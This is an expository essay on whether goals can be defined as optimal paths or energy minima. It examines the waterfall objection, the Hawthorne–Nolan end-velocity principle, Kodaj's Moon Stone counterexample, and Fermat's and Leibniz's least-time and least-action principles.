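# Minimum-energy accounts of goal-directed processes and the waterfall counterexample

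## Goals, end states and energy minima

Teleology (from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal) is directedness towards an end, or the explanation of something by the end it serves. People often explain things this way, saying for example that bees huddle together to keep warm or that a salmon swims upriver to reach the stream where it hatched. Philosophers disagree about what makes such explanations true, and about whether anything without a mind can have a goal. An onlooker could predict that water running over a cliff will end in the pool below and that a rat running through a maze will end at the food in the middle, yet only the rat seems to have a goal.

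Desire may explain why the rat has a goal and the water does not, but people also ascribe goals to seeds and embryos, which have no desires. Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, considers the view that whatever has a goal literally has a mind, and finds it unhelpful. Someone who thinks that a foetus develops towards birth does not mean that it has plans. Saying that a foetus merely resembles a planner only restates the problem, which was to explain what the resemblance consists in.

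Some philosophers have tried to define goals without mentioning minds. John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan proposed in 2006, roughly, that a goal-directed thing always takes the fastest path towards its end. A reviewer of Kodaj's paper grouped this with "minimum energy" conceptions and objected that they would make even a waterfall goal-directed. The reviewer's label is loose and covers any account on which having a goal consists in following an optimal path or moving to a minimum of energy or some similar quantity.

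### Goals and end states

The end state of a process is the state in which it finishes, for whatever reason. A goal is a state for the sake of which the process goes on. The pool below a waterfall is an end state but apparently nobody's goal. A process can also have a goal that never becomes its end state. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) mentions the salmon whose home stream has dried up. The fish still has the goal of reaching the stream, but it will finish somewhere else. Some goals are not destinations. A human body, for example, holds its temperature near 37 degrees Celsius for as long as it lives.

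A function is different from a goal. Tugby argues in *Teleology* that a thing performs a function when it contributes to a goal of some system. A coat peg therefore has a function but no goal of its own. Okasha similarly says that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. A single behaviour can have both a goal and a function, and the two can differ. The philosopher Larry Wright described freshwater plankton that rise and sink during the day. He argued that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, as experiments with lamps can show, while the function of the movement is to keep their oxygen supply steady. Okasha thinks escape from predators is the likelier benefit, but he accepts that the benefit and the goal may be distinct.

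Nearly every definition also uses the term "disposition", which means a tendency that a thing has now, whether or not it ever shows. For example, a wine glass is fragile even while it stands safely in the cupboard. Dispositions suit the study of goal-directed processes because a thing can have a goal even when it is making no progress toward it, or never will.

### Water running downhill

Rain falling on hilly country illustrates all the physics used in the later cases. A kilogram of water ten metres above a lake has about 98 joules of potential energy, the energy it has because of its height. This is mass times the strength of gravity times height, or 1 × 9.8 × 10. As the water runs down, its potential energy becomes energy of motion, which friction and splashing turn into heat, enough to warm the water by roughly a fiftieth of a degree. Physicists call this loss of usable energy dissipation.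 Once the waves have died down, the forces on the water balance and it stays where it is. This is a stable equilibrium, because a small disturbance dies away.

A system settles at a minimum of potential energy only if something dissipates its surplus energy. Without friction, water flowing downhill would rise up the far bank to its starting height and keep moving back and forth forever. The minimum where a system settles may also be only a local one. Water in a mountain lake stays there, even though the sea is far lower, because every way out of the lake first goes uphill.

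Mathematicians describe the same pattern more generally by treating every possible condition of a system as a point in a "state space" and a process as a path through that space. An attractor is a state, or set of states, to which the system tends from many nearby starting points. *Attractors*, a 1998 entry on the systems theory site Principia Cybernetica Web, defines it more strictly, as a region that the system can enter but not leave and that contains no smaller region of the kind. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the system ends at that attractor. The name comes from geography, and both this entry and Complexity Explorer's glossary entry *basin of attraction* explain it by drainage. Each lake is an attractor, and the land that drains into it is its basin. Two raindrops that land close together on either side of a ridge can end in different lakes.

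An attractor need not be a state of rest. The pendulum of a spring-driven clock settles into the same regular swing from various starting positions and keeps swinging. So "it ends at an attractor" covers more cases than "it ends at a minimum of energy". The word "attractor" is misleading in one respect, since a lake does not pull the rain towards itself. Gravity and the local slope determine where the water goes at each point on the hillside, and one can explain every step of its descent without mentioning the lake. It is much less clear that one could explain the rat's behaviour without mentioning the food.

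Plasticity describes behaviour that reaches the same end from many different starting points. For example, the rat gets to the food whichever entrance it starts from. In Kodaj's wording, moderate changes to the initial state make virtually no difference to the final one.

Persistence is correcting course when something blocks or deflects the approach to the end, as when a rat finds one passage closed and tries another. Kodaj is concerned with obstacles, whereas *Living systems are targeted* (2025), a critique of one recent theory of goals, describes persistence as returning to the same trajectory after a disturbance. The two differ slightly, because a process may recover after being pushed off course and still be unable to get around an obstacle.

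Tugby notes that both properties come in degrees. Plasticity by itself is a weak requirement, since even rain meets it with respect to any lake that drains a large area.

### Why a goal is not a cause in the future

If the rat turns left because of the food it will reach, the cause seems to come after its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) cites the biologist Ernst Mayr, who in 1988 listed backwards causation among four reasons why teleological notions remain controversial in biology.

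Kodaj rejects the view that the future state causes the activity leading up to it, though he sees some attraction in it. Metaphysicians already discuss backwards causation as a possibility, and the view would give goals the same explanatory standing as causes. His objection, which he credits to Hawthorne and Nolan, is that an event that never happens causes nothing. If goals were future causes, every goal-directed process would therefore have to reach its goal, and some don't. Suppose that the development of a foetus is goal-directed, and that an accident unconnected with that development kills it at three months. The birth never happens, so it can't have caused the three months of growth, yet that growth was for the sake of an end.

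The argument does not assume that causes must come before their effects, so it would still hold if some causes turned out not to. Saying that only successful processes have future causes does not help much either. Two foetuses might develop identically for three months before an accident stops one of them from developing fully. It would be odd if their growth before the accident needed two different kinds of explanation.

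A more ingenious defence appeals to merely possible events. Perhaps the cause of the arrested development is a birth in another possible world where the accident did not occur. Kodaj answers that causation between possible worlds is an unfamiliar and very likely incoherent idea, since what is not actual has no power to do anything. (A reviewer supplied the example of the bogeyman, who cannot hurt a child if he is not in the room.) His second reply, which seems better, is that seeking a goal ought to be a feature of the thing that seeks it, whereas this proposal would locate the directedness of a failed process outside the actual world.

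Tugby reaches the same verdict using the example of a knife that never cuts anything. Its function is still to cut, but there is no future cutting that could act backwards in time. He concludes that the worry about backwards causation rests on a misunderstanding, because claims about what a thing is for are at least partly claims about what it can do now. As he acknowledges, this does not remove the difficulty. If nothing in the future does the directing, something in the present must be directed at a state that may never exist, and it is hard to say what that something is.

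In human action, the agent's intention, which exists before the action, plays this role. Mayr proposed a biological counterpart, an evolved and mostly genetic program that exists before the process starts. Okasha regards the program as at best a metaphor. He thinks that if any single thing unites goal-directed processes, the most promising candidate is an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the goal. Others, including Kodaj, appeal to dispositions.

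### Testing a definition

A definition of having a goal takes the form "x has the goal G if and only if some condition holds", and philosophers test it by looking for cases where one half is true and the other is false. A definition can fail by excluding things that do have goals. Okasha reports an objection of this type from Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science who wrote on goals from the 1950s to the 1970s. Nagel complained that definitions modelled on wanting cannot cover a tadpole's growth into a frog, because nothing in the tadpole's genetic material usefully resembles a desire.

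A definition can also be overbroad, including things that it should exclude. Nagel made this objection to Mayr's account of goals in terms of evolved programs. He argued that the knee reflex is programmed if anything is, but nobody would say that the kicking leg has a goal. The waterfall objection is also a charge of overbreadth. If the definition is meant to state what having a goal is, and not just which familiar things have one, invented cases count against it as well as real ones.

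When a definition classifies a case in a surprising way, its defender can amend the definition, abandon it or accept the result. The choice depends on how much one trusts the initial judgments about which cases are goal-directed. Okasha observes that Mayr and Nagel both assumed they knew which processes were goal-directed, apart from a few problem cases, and used those judgments as the data for their theories. He doubts that they were entitled to this assumption. Biologists seldom use "goal-directed" as a technical term. The processes called goal-directed, from tissue repair to foraging to writing an article, work in quite different ways. Psychologists have also found that people, from an early age, see purpose where there is none. Okasha suggests that these processes may have nothing in common except the reaction they produce in observers.

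Tugby is also wary of relying heavily on intuitions about cases. Since plasticity and persistence come in degrees, he asks why we should not grant a very simple system a very small degree of goal-directedness. Babcock and McShea (2023) go a long way in this direction in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, which uses the physicist's notion of a field to explain how goal-directed systems work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their approach as aiming for complete generality, with a single account of living and lifeless examples, and reports the objection that it is too permissive to make sense of biological teleology in particular.

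The argument against accepting every surprising result of a definition is that doing so can change the subject. Kodaj remarks that one may use "leg" so that dogs have five, by counting the tail. Nothing about dogs follows from that. A writer who grants goals to waterfalls has to show more than that the definition yields this result. The wider use of "goal" must mark a real likeness between waterfalls and rats, and explain something that the narrower use left obscure.

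### Reducing goals, or taking them as basic

People who offer these definitions have different aims. Ernest Nagel's was reductive. He wanted to show that every statement about goals is equivalent to one that mentions only ordinary physical facts, such as how the parts of a system respond when one of them changes. On this view, biologists can keep talking about goals, and what they say is true, but it describes nothing beyond the mechanism. Statements about goals differ from statements about mechanism in emphasis, because they focus on where a process is going rather than on the conditions that produced it.

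The other project is to work out what goals would be if no such translation were possible. Hawthorne and Nolan's proposal and Kodaj's own both belong to this project. Kodaj counts a goal as irreducible, or "spooky", when a thing has a plastic and persistent disposition to reach some state and that disposition does not reduce to the properties of the thing's parts or of anything else. This work does not require believing that such goals exist. Kodaj's main reason for doing it is that nobody is entitled to say that science has abolished irreducible goals without a reasonably clear idea of what they would have been.

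Tugby argues that many goals rest on powers that are real and irreducible features of the world. Thomas Nagel (not Ernest Nagel) makes a bolder claim. If his kind of teleology is real, some later states of the world are significantly more probable than the laws of physics alone would make them. The physicist Sean Carroll discusses this claim in a blog post named after Nagel's book, *Mind and Cosmos*.

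The waterfall raises a different problem for each project. Ernest Nagel's needs a list of physical conditions that rats meet and waterfalls do not, so if falling water meets every condition, the list is too short. The second project's definition can be correct even if nothing in nature fits it, which is what most physicalists expect, but it must describe something that would deserve to be called a goal if it existed. Even if nobody can reduce water's tendency to run downhill to anything simpler, that tendency is not obviously a goal.

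## A rock falling to the centre of the Earth: the Hawthorne–Nolan principle

Hawthorne and Nolan set out their proposal in "What Would Teleological Causation Be?", a chapter of Hawthorne's collection *Metaphysical Essays* (2006). They begin with Aristotle's natural philosophy, in which knowing a thing's end helps to predict and explain what it does. Someone who knows that an acorn's end is to become an oak, and knows a little about the conditions acorns need, can predict much of how it will sprout. On this view, a rabbit runs from a fox because it seeks to stay alive. A rock seeks the centre of the Earth, which is why it falls when released and why it damages the carpet or foot it lands on.

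The rock sounds the oddest of the three today. Thomas Hobbes mocked the idea as early as 1651, in a passage that Kodaj quotes, complaining that philosophers who explained falling by an endeavour to be lower wrote "as if stones and metals had a desire". Hawthorne and Nolan still use the rock as their stock example. It has advantages, since a rock has no mind to complicate the example and its supposed end is a place, so one can measure its progress in metres. Kodaj takes no position on whether the example is fair to Aristotle, and the dispute about the principle does not depend on that.

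Hawthorne and Nolan ask what teleological causation *would* be, and try to soften the suspicion that an end is the wrong sort of thing to be a cause. A push causes a movement by producing it, while an end does not seem to produce anything. But "cause" can also mean whatever belongs in the answer to a "why" question. "Because it seeks to stay alive" is a sensible answer to why the rabbit ran, whether or not its survival brings anything about.

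In his review of the collection, also titled *Metaphysical Essays*, Lowe lists the chapter as one of six essays new to the volume. He also reports that Hawthorne says he has no comprehensive metaphysical system to offer, so the chapter need not be part of a larger case for Aristotle. Feser (2013), in *The return of final causality*, places the chapter among recent works that sympathetically reconsider something like the Aristotelian view.

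It is not clear whether the chapter answers the question in its title with a definition of what it is for anything at all to have a goal, or with an example of what a law of nature could look like if it mentioned ends. Kodaj treats the answer as a definition and looks for counterexamples. Some of them are much weaker objections if the answer is an example.

### From the fastest route to the fastest next step

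If someone drops a rock into a well, it is logically possible for the rock to go straight down, spiral down, or go off to one side. In Kodaj's account, roughly, the rock "chooses" a path that takes it to the centre of the Earth at least as fast as any other available path. "Chooses" means only that the rock is disposed to move that way, so Hobbes's joke about stones with desires does not apply.

This fastest-route version gives the wrong result when there is a bucket in the way. Suppose the bucket hangs in the well three metres below the rock and, for simplicity, that the rock moves at a steady one metre per second. If the rock goes straight down, it lands in the bucket after three seconds and gets no closer to the centre of the Earth. If it swerves around the bucket, it reaches the centre only a moment later than it would have without the bucket. The fastest-route version therefore predicts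 that the rock will swerve, but a real rock falls into the bucket.

To fix this, Hawthorne and Nolan compare only what happens next, rather than whole journeys. They use end-velocity, which is the rate at which the distance between a thing and its end shrinks. A rock moving at one metre per second has an end-velocity of one metre per second if it is going straight down, about 0.87 if it is going down at 30 degrees from the vertical, zero if it is going sideways, and minus one if it is going straight up.

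In Kodaj's formulation, the revised principle is that at any time *t* the rock continues on a path that, for some period after *t*, gives it a greater end-velocity than any alternative path compatible with the relevant constraints. At the moment of release, going straight down beats any slanting path, so the rock goes straight down. It doesn't swerve at the last moment either, because a centimetre above the floor of the bucket, straight down is still the quickest way to get closer to the centre of the Earth, even though the floor will soon stop it. Once the rock is in the bucket, the only ways out go upwards, and staying put, with an end-velocity of zero, is better than climbing, so the rock is stuck there like the water in a mountain lake.

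The phrase "for some period after *t*" is needed because comparing end-velocities at a single instant would not be enough. A rock released from rest has a speed of zero at that instant, whichever way it is about to go. But the period must also be allowed to be short. Over the first ten seconds, a rock that swerves around the bucket gets nearly ten metres closer to the centre of the Earth, while a rock that drops into it gets only three metres closer. If the principle fixed the period at ten seconds, it would again imply that the rock swerves. The principle as stated avoids this because it allows any period, and a hundredth of a second is long enough.

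Kodaj's formulation also differs slightly from his summary of it. The formulation requires the rock to do better than it would on any alternative path, whereas the summary requires only that it do at least as well. A rock balanced on the ridge of a symmetrical roof has two equally good ways down, so under the formulation it could take neither. The summary allows either, and the later objections do not depend on the difference.

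### What else the rock could have done

An alternative path is another way the rock could have gone on from where it is, given the same past. The relevant constraints determine which of these paths are open to it. Kodaj's formulation does not list them, and a lot depends on what they are. Obviously, the rock can't pass through the wall of the well or the floor of the bucket. Something must also limit its speed, because otherwise there would be a faster alternative to every path, and none would be the fastest.

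Taking the constraints to be the laws of physics, together with the rock's present position and velocity, may leave too few alternatives. If the laws are deterministic, the present state of the world allows only one future, so the rock has only one possible path. That path is trivially better than every alternative, whatever the end, because there are no alternatives. A falling rock would then count as seeking the Moon as well as the centre of the Earth.

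So the constraints must leave the rock several possible paths while ensuring that one of them is the fastest. In a world where rocks sought their ends in this way, the other laws of motion would not fully determine a rock's path, and the law about ends would have to determine the rest. This is coherent but quite different from classical physics, where a full account of the forces on a rock explains its motion without reference to an end.

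### The Moon Stone

Kodaj's first counterexample is an imaginary rock called the Moon Stone. Every five seconds it jumps instantaneously towards the Moon, unless something is holding it back or it is already there. The jump covers 99.9 per cent of the remaining distance if the rock is more than a kilometre from the Moon's surface, and all of the distance otherwise. Between jumps, the Moon Stone obeys the Hawthorne–Nolan principle with the centre of the Earth as its end.

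Suppose someone releases the stone on the Earth, about 384,000 kilometres from the Moon. It is 384 kilometres away after the jump at five seconds, about 0.4 kilometres away after the jump at ten seconds, and on the surface after the jump at fifteen seconds. (It also falls back towards the Earth before each jump, but by less than a kilometre if it falls like an ordinary stone.) The last kilometre needs a special rule because a stone that always covered 99.9 per cent of the remaining distance would never arrive.

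During these fifteen seconds the Moon Stone satisfies the principle at every moment with respect to the centre of the Earth. Even a thousandth of a second before a jump, there is a still shorter period in which the stone is falling towards the Earth as fast as it can, which is enough to satisfy the principle. Read as a definition, then, the principle implies that the stone's goal is the centre of the Earth. Kodaj thinks it is clear that its goal, if it has one, is the Moon. The stone gets there efficiently, given that an ordinary rock dropped down an airless shaft would need about twenty minutes to reach the centre of the Earth, which is a sixtieth as far away as the Moon.

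In this example, the stone satisfies the condition for a goal that it does not have, so the condition is not sufficient. The condition is also not necessary, because the stone fails it for the goal that it does have by falling away from the Moon between jumps, when hovering in place would have been better.

The charge that the condition is not sufficient relies on the jumps taking no time. If each took even a millisecond, the stone would at moments be moving away from the centre of the Earth, and reaching the centre would no longer count as its goal under the principle. Kodaj considers repairing the principle along these lines by requiring the end-velocity to be well defined throughout the journey. An instantaneous jump has no definite speed, so the Moon Stone would not count as seeking the centre of the Earth. But Kodaj objects that it would not count as seeking the Moon either, and that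 it also sounds wrong to say it has no goal at all.

One can argue that the condition is not necessary without appealing to impossible jumps. A salmon that rests between bursts of swimming, and drifts a little way downstream each time, is still on its way to its home stream. One could reply that tiredness is among the constraints and that the fish is doing as well as a tired fish can. That seems fair, but it doesn't cover a salmon that dawdles without being tired, which is also on its way home.

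### Does it matter that the stone is impossible?

A reviewer of Kodaj's paper objected that the Moon Stone is physically impossible and contrary to sane intuitions about motion. It is certainly impossible in our world, because light takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and the stone covers nearly all of that distance instantly.

Kodaj replies that a definition of goals must be metaphysically necessary, meaning that it must hold in every possible world, including worlds with different laws of nature. The Moon Stone therefore need only be possible in one of these worlds. Its behaviour follows two simple rules that contain no contradiction.

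A defender of the principle might say that it need only hold in worlds with our laws. Kodaj replies, first, that a statement of the essence of goals should not depend on what the laws of nature happen to be, and second, that real stones break the principle, so it can't be a consequence of our laws. His example is a stone released at the International Space Station, which keeps the station's speed of nearly eight kilometres per second and so goes on circling the Earth. It stays at roughly the same distance from the centre, so its end-velocity is about zero, although nothing solid is in its way for hundreds of kilometres below it.

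More ordinary stones also violate the principle. A stone thrown into the air first moves away from its supposed goal, the centre of the Earth. A stone dropped down an airless shaft through the Earth would pass the centre at nearly eight kilometres per second and climb the other side, whereas the principle implies that it would stop at the centre if it could.

One could reply that a stone's existing velocity is one of the constraints, since nothing can lose eight kilometres per second in an instant. This is reasonable, but it starts to put ordinary physics into the constraints. If one also adds gravity, so that the stone must accelerate exactly as Newton's laws require, the stone has only one possible path and the principle is trivially true again. Kodaj does not count the principle's falsity against it, because he is looking for a notion of goals that physicalists would reject, and he thinks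 this one qualifies.

His argument has a gap, however, if the principle is only a specimen of a teleological law. 

A law need not hold in every possible world, and a merely possible law need not even hold in ours. It only has to be coherent and deserve the name "teleological". If the principle describes a merely possible law, orbiting stones show only that our world has a different law, and the Moon Stone shows only that there could be more than one law about ends. Kodaj writes that he cannot see what weaker status the principle might have, but being a merely possible law seems to be one. His formulation even suggests this status, since it covers only the rock, and he has to generalise it himself to get a condition on goals as such.

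Read in this way, the principle is an example of a teleological law but does not explain what makes a law teleological. A law on which rocks always head for the centre of the Earth at top speed might just describe an unusual force, with the centre being where the rocks happen to end up. Kodaj notes that the wording recalls the least-action principles of modern physics, which also pick out a path as optimal in some respect. To call the rock's law teleological, one must add that the rock moves as it does *because* the path leads to its goal, but a definition of goals was supposed to explain that "because".

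### Armies and embryos

Kodaj thinks a much more fundamental objection is that the principle is hard to extend to ends that are not places. He imagines a ruler, Louis, who is trying to conquer Prussia. If the principle applied to all ends, what Louis does on a given day would be directed at conquest only if it were part of the fastest possible campaign. But Louis might deliberately delay in order to win more decisively, and the delay would then be directed at conquest too. Kodaj also argues that even if a foetus's development is directed at becoming a healthy baby, it does not follow that its biochemical processes get it there as fast as possible.

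The rock's distance from its end point is a length, but a half-fought war's distance from victory is much harder to define. A general who gives up a province to save his army is moving away from his goal if we count provinces, but he may be moving towards it if we count surviving troops. Embryos raise the same problem. A human hand begins as a paddle, and the fingers separate when the cells between them die. Measured by the amount of tissue, this is a step backwards, even though it brings the embryo closer to having a hand.

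Perhaps we should measure distance in time, so that a thing is close to its end when it could get there soon. A week spent waiting for guns could then be progress, provided there was no quicker way to victory. But this brings back the problem of the bucket. By this measure, a rock in a bucket is a long way from the centre of the Earth, however low the bucket hangs, because it may never get out. Swerving around the bucket would therefore be the fastest way to get closer at each moment, so the principle implies that the rock would swerve, when in fact it would fall in. The principle needs one measure of distance for rocks and another for generals, who do go around obstacles.

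Even with a suitable measure, speed would be the wrong test, because a process can be directed at an end without reaching it quickly. Someone who takes the scenic route to the shops is still going to the shops, and a baby born at 41 weeks was developing towards birth no less than one born at 38. This objection does not depend on invented physics, and it is hard to see how a definition based on speed could avoid it. The objection matters less if the principle is a sample law, since a law about rocks does not have to apply to kings.

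### Laws of nature that mention ends

Later writers have mostly been interested in the possibility of such laws. In *The Problem of Nomological Harmony*, Cutter and Saad ask why the laws of our universe apply to the things in it, when there might have been laws about charged particles and no charged particles. They concentrate on fundamental dynamical laws, which constrain how the universe changes and which no other such laws explain. The familiar candidates take one physical state to another, but Cutter and Saad add that it is at least conceptually possible for laws to work on non-physical states such as experiences or reasons. They cite Hawthorne and Nolan, among others, here, but their own argument does not use end-velocity.

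Saad had proposed a law of this kind himself in 2019. It biases experiences towards causing the effects that they rationalise, or give one reason to bring about. Pain, for example, might tend to make people pull their hands away because pain is a reason to do so. The law sets no condition on how quickly these effects come about. Saad uses it to address why people think that consciousness is hard to explain in physical terms. If experiences tend to cause the judgments that they justify, it is not just luck that consciousness helps to explain what people believe about it.

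Thomas Nagel's teleological laws are closer to the rock example. They would make some steps more probable because those steps lie on paths with a higher "velocity" towards certain outcomes, such as the formation of living things. These paths run through possible states of matter, so Nagel's velocity, like the conquest of Prussia, requires a measure of distance between states that are not places. His laws would also only raise the chance of a step, whereas the Hawthorne–Nolan principle would guarantee it. Nagel accepts that this is possible only if the laws of physics are not fully deterministic, the same condition that left the rock with alternatives.

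David Yates criticised these laws in a 2013 critical notice, also titled *Mind and Cosmos*. He argues that Nagel wants them both to make the appearance of life and consciousness probable and to make it more than a coincidence, and points out that a theory can do either without the other. A law that gave matter a high velocity towards brains would make brains likely, but it might still be a coincidence that brains are conscious. Yates suggests that to remove the coincidence, the laws would have to be as they are in order that consciousness should someday arise, and a high velocity towards brains does not meet that condition.

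## A ray of light: least-time and least-action principles

Kodaj remarks that the Hawthorne–Nolan principle recalls the least-action principles of physics. The remark helps explain why a critic would group the principle with "minimum energy" conceptions. Some laws of physics say that a thing takes a path that is optimal in some respect. One of the oldest concerns light, and anyone can check it with a calculator.

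### Light entering water

Light bends when it passes from air into water. A ray that meets the surface at 45 degrees from the vertical continues at about 32 degrees. Under the law of refraction, the ratio of the sines of the two angles is constant for a given pair of materials. For air and water the ratio is about 1.33, the refractive index of water. The sine of 45 degrees is 0.707, and dividing this by 1.33 gives 0.532, the sine of 32.1 degrees.

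Descartes published the law of refraction in 1637, with an argument about tennis balls passing through thin cloth. McDonough (2009), in *Leibniz on Natural Teleology and the Laws of Optics*, recounts that Pierre de Fermat thought the argument fallacious and tried a different approach. Fermat assumed that light always takes the quickest path between two points and, to his astonishment, derived the law he had set out to refute.

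Suppose a lamp hangs one metre above a pool, and a coin lies one metre below the surface and 1.63 metres to the side. Light travels 1.33 times faster in air than in water, so a path that goes further through the air can take less time, much as a lifeguard can save time by running along the beach before swimming out. The table compares three paths, each made of two straight segments.

| Where the light enters the water, measured sideways from the lamp | Length of path | Time in nanoseconds |
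|---|---|---|
| 0.81 m (a straight line to the coin) | 2.58 m | 10.02 |
| 1.00 m | 2.59 m | 9.96 |
| 1.20 m | 2.65 m | 10.04 |

The quickest path enters the water one metre along, where it meets the surface at 45 degrees. If the entry point moves one millimetre further from the lamp, the part of the path in air grows by 0.707 millimetres (one millimetre times the sine of 45 degrees), and the part in water shrinks by 0.532 millimetres (one millimetre times the sine of 32.1 degrees). Light takes as long to cross 0.532 millimetres of water as 0.707 millimetres of air, so the two changes in travel time cancel. If they did not, moving the entry point one way or the other would give a quicker path. They cancel exactly when the sine of the angle in air is 1.33 times the sine of the angle in water, which is the law of refraction.

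Fermat had to assume that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Descartes's followers believed the opposite, and experiments settled the matter in Fermat's favour only in the mid-nineteenth century.

### Stationary action

A similar principle covers moving bodies. It concerns a quantity called the action, which belongs to a whole path. In the modern version, due to William Rowan Hamilton, one takes the kinetic energy (energy of motion) minus the potential energy at each moment and adds up the results over the journey:

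S = ∫ (T − V) dt

Here S is the action, T the kinetic energy and V the potential energy. The principle of stationary action is that δS = 0 for the path a body actually takes, which means that a very small change to the path leaves the action unchanged to first order. All the paths compared start at the same place and time, and end at the same place and time.

A one-kilogram ball leaves a hand and returns to it two seconds later. If, for simplicity, we compare only paths on which the ball rises *h* metres and falls back at a constant acceleration, the action is 4/3 × *h* × (*h* − 9.8) joule-seconds. This is zero if the ball stays in the hand or rises 9.8 metres. It is lowest, at about −32, if the ball rises 4.9 metres, which is how high a real ball rises in a two-second throw. The action is called "stationary" at this height because small changes in height hardly alter it. Rising 5 metres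 instead of 4.9 changes the action by about 0.01, whereas rising 2.1 metres instead of 2 changes it by about 0.76.

### Why "least" is inaccurate

A stationary quantity can be at a minimum, a maximum or a saddle point, just as the ground is level at the bottom of a valley, the top of a hill and the top of a mountain pass. The pass is a saddle point because it is the highest point on the road across but the lowest point on the ridge.

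In a round room two metres across with a mirrored wall, a lamp stands against the wall and an eye is directly opposite, at the same height. Some light reaches the eye after bouncing off the wall halfway round, having travelled 2.83 metres. If it bounced 30 degrees further along the wall, it would travel only 2.73 metres, and if it bounced 30 centimetres higher up, it would travel 2.89 metres. The path it takes is therefore the longest of those that bounce at the height of the lamp, and a saddle point once we include paths that bounce higher or lower. Fermat's fix for mirrors like this was to replace the curved surface with a flat one touching it at the point of reflection. McDonough notes that Fermat's opponents could only see this as ad hoc.

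Pierre Maupertuis, who announced the principle of least action in 1744, meant "least" literally. He defined action as mass times speed times distance, and thought that nature uses as little of it as possible. Veldman (2023), in *Mathematizing Metaphysics*, argues that the attempt to express this idea mathematically refuted it. Jean d'Alembert and Patrick d'Arcy pointed out the problem with concave mirrors in the 1750s, but Veldman doubts that this objection was decisive on its own, because a defender could have said that nature prefers a minimum wherever there is one.

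Maupertuis also claimed that the principle was universal, but he needed one version for the paths of particles, another for collisions and a third for bodies at rest, and each minimised a different quantity. Leonhard Euler tried to derive the version for paths from the version for rest, using the premise that nature intends to be sparing, and got a result with the wrong sign. He then wrote that the difference between a maximum and a minimum does not matter in nature, which seems to abandon that premise. Joseph-Louis Lagrange later described the principle as a simple result of the laws of mechanics.

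### Whole paths, next steps and resting places

Talk of "minimum energy" still runs together principles that differ as much as Maupertuis's did. Fermat's principle and stationary action are whole-path principles. They compare complete journeys between a fixed start and a fixed end, so they cannot tell us where a ray will finish unless we already know. A next-step principle compares only what a thing could do next, given where it is now. A settling principle concerns only the resting place. Like rain running down to a lake, a system that keeps losing energy ends at a local minimum of potential energy, by whatever route and however slowly. (Potential energy is then a guide to where the system is heading, a role that mathematicians generalise with the notion of a Lyapunov function.)

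Under the Hawthorne–Nolan principle, a thing always moves so as to approach its end fastest for some period afterwards. This next-step principle would give the wrong result for light. The fastest way to get closer to the coin is always to head straight for it, so a ray with the coin as its end would not bend at the surface. It would take the straight path in the table and arrive 0.06 nanoseconds later than a ray on the fastest path. The fastest-route version, which Hawthorne and Nolan gave up because of the bucket in the well, is much closer to Fermat's principle.

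Measuring the ray's distance from the coin in travel time instead of metres would make the next-step principle give the right path. But knowing the shortest travel time from each point requires first finding the quickest path from there, so this reintroduces the whole-path principle.

Stationary action also differs from the settling principle. The ball's path of least action takes it 4.9 metres up, where its potential energy is 48 joules higher than in the hand. The standard form of stationary action covers only forces that conserve energy, while a system settles only if it loses energy. Physicists can extend the action principle to systems with friction, as *Hamiltonian treatment of non-conservative systems* (2025) does, but this requires additional mathematics. Water's ending up in the lowest place it can reach is therefore not an instance of the principle of least action as textbooks state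 it.

### Leibniz's case for final causes

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought that optics gave final causes (ends that explain what leads up to them) a place in the new physics. He first had to deal with the curved mirrors, so he proposed that light takes the "most determined" path, meaning one that is unique in its ease. He calculated ease by multiplying the length of the path by the resistance of the material.

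In the round room, a path that bounces 30 degrees to one side of the halfway point is as long as the path that bounces 30 degrees to the other side. As the bounce moves towards the halfway point, the two paths get closer together, and at the halfway point they merge. The path there is unique whether it is the longest or the shortest, so Leibniz did not need Fermat's flat surfaces. He found such points by setting a derivative to zero. Using resistance instead of time also let him derive the law of refraction while agreeing with Descartes's followers about the speed of light in water. They were wrong about the speed, but this doesn't affect his treatment of mirrors.

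Given that light starts at the lamp and ends at the eye, the most-determined-path principle determines where it must hit the mirror. Leibniz counted this as an explanation by an end, since the light hits the mirror there *in order to* reach the eye by the easiest path. McDonough finds that it resembles ordinary explanations by goals in two ways. It appeals to an outcome, and if the mirror or the material had been different, the light would have taken a different path that was still the easiest. Likewise, a bear that swats at a beehive to get honey would have climbed a tree if the honey had been up there.

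A law of nature determines the path of light, and Leibniz did not think that light plans its route. A law about outcomes does not require a ray to think, any more than a law about collisions does. Leibniz held that one could in principle explain everything in nature both mechanically and by final causes, so he did not think that final causes fill gaps in mechanical explanation. He thought that using final causes was often the easier way to make discoveries.

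McDonough also discusses Jonathan Bennett's objection that if light's behaviour is teleological, so is that of water poured into a pool, because its molecules move in a way that leaves the surface flat. Bennett took this conclusion to be absurd. McDonough replies on Leibniz's behalf that one could accept it, since common sense has been an unreliable guide in physics. This is a fair reply to an appeal to intuition, but it still depends on whether the analogy between light and the bear is a good one.

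A ray of light is less like a goal-directed process than it looks. If a narrow beam enters a pool one metre deep at 45 degrees, it hits the bottom 0.63 metres beyond the point of entry. If someone drains the pool, the beam goes straight on and hits the bottom one metre beyond the point of entry. It does not correct its course to reach the old spot, as a rat would in a maze that had changed. Each path is the quickest to the spot where the beam lands, so neither spot is special. Light from a lamp seems more persistent because the lamp shines in all directions and we consider only the ray that reaches the eye.

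McDonough describes the goal as "reaching its endpoint by the easiest path", which would cover both beams. But then the beam has the same goal wherever it lands, so the goal is no longer a particular state for it to reach.

### The moment-by-moment law

The standard objection to Leibniz is that the path principle has an equivalent that doesn't refer to where the path ends. *Variational Principles for Hamiltonian Systems* (2024) states that a path between fixed endpoints makes the action stationary if and only if it satisfies the Euler–Lagrange equation, which applies at each moment. For the ball, this equation is Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration. Someone who knows how the ball left the hand and what forces act on it can work out its path step by step.

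Leibniz noticed that every part of a path of quickest descent is also the quickest path between its own two ends. This makes the equivalence less surprising, because as we take shorter and shorter parts, the condition on the whole path becomes a condition on each moment.

Wolfgang Yourgrau and Stanley Mandelstam concluded in a 1968 book that the choice between the two forms is a matter of convenience. They noted that if the path principle really expressed a purpose, rewriting it as a moment-by-moment law would amount to, in Henry Margenau's phrase, "transmuting a purpose into a cause". It seems more reasonable to say that the path principle never added a goal.

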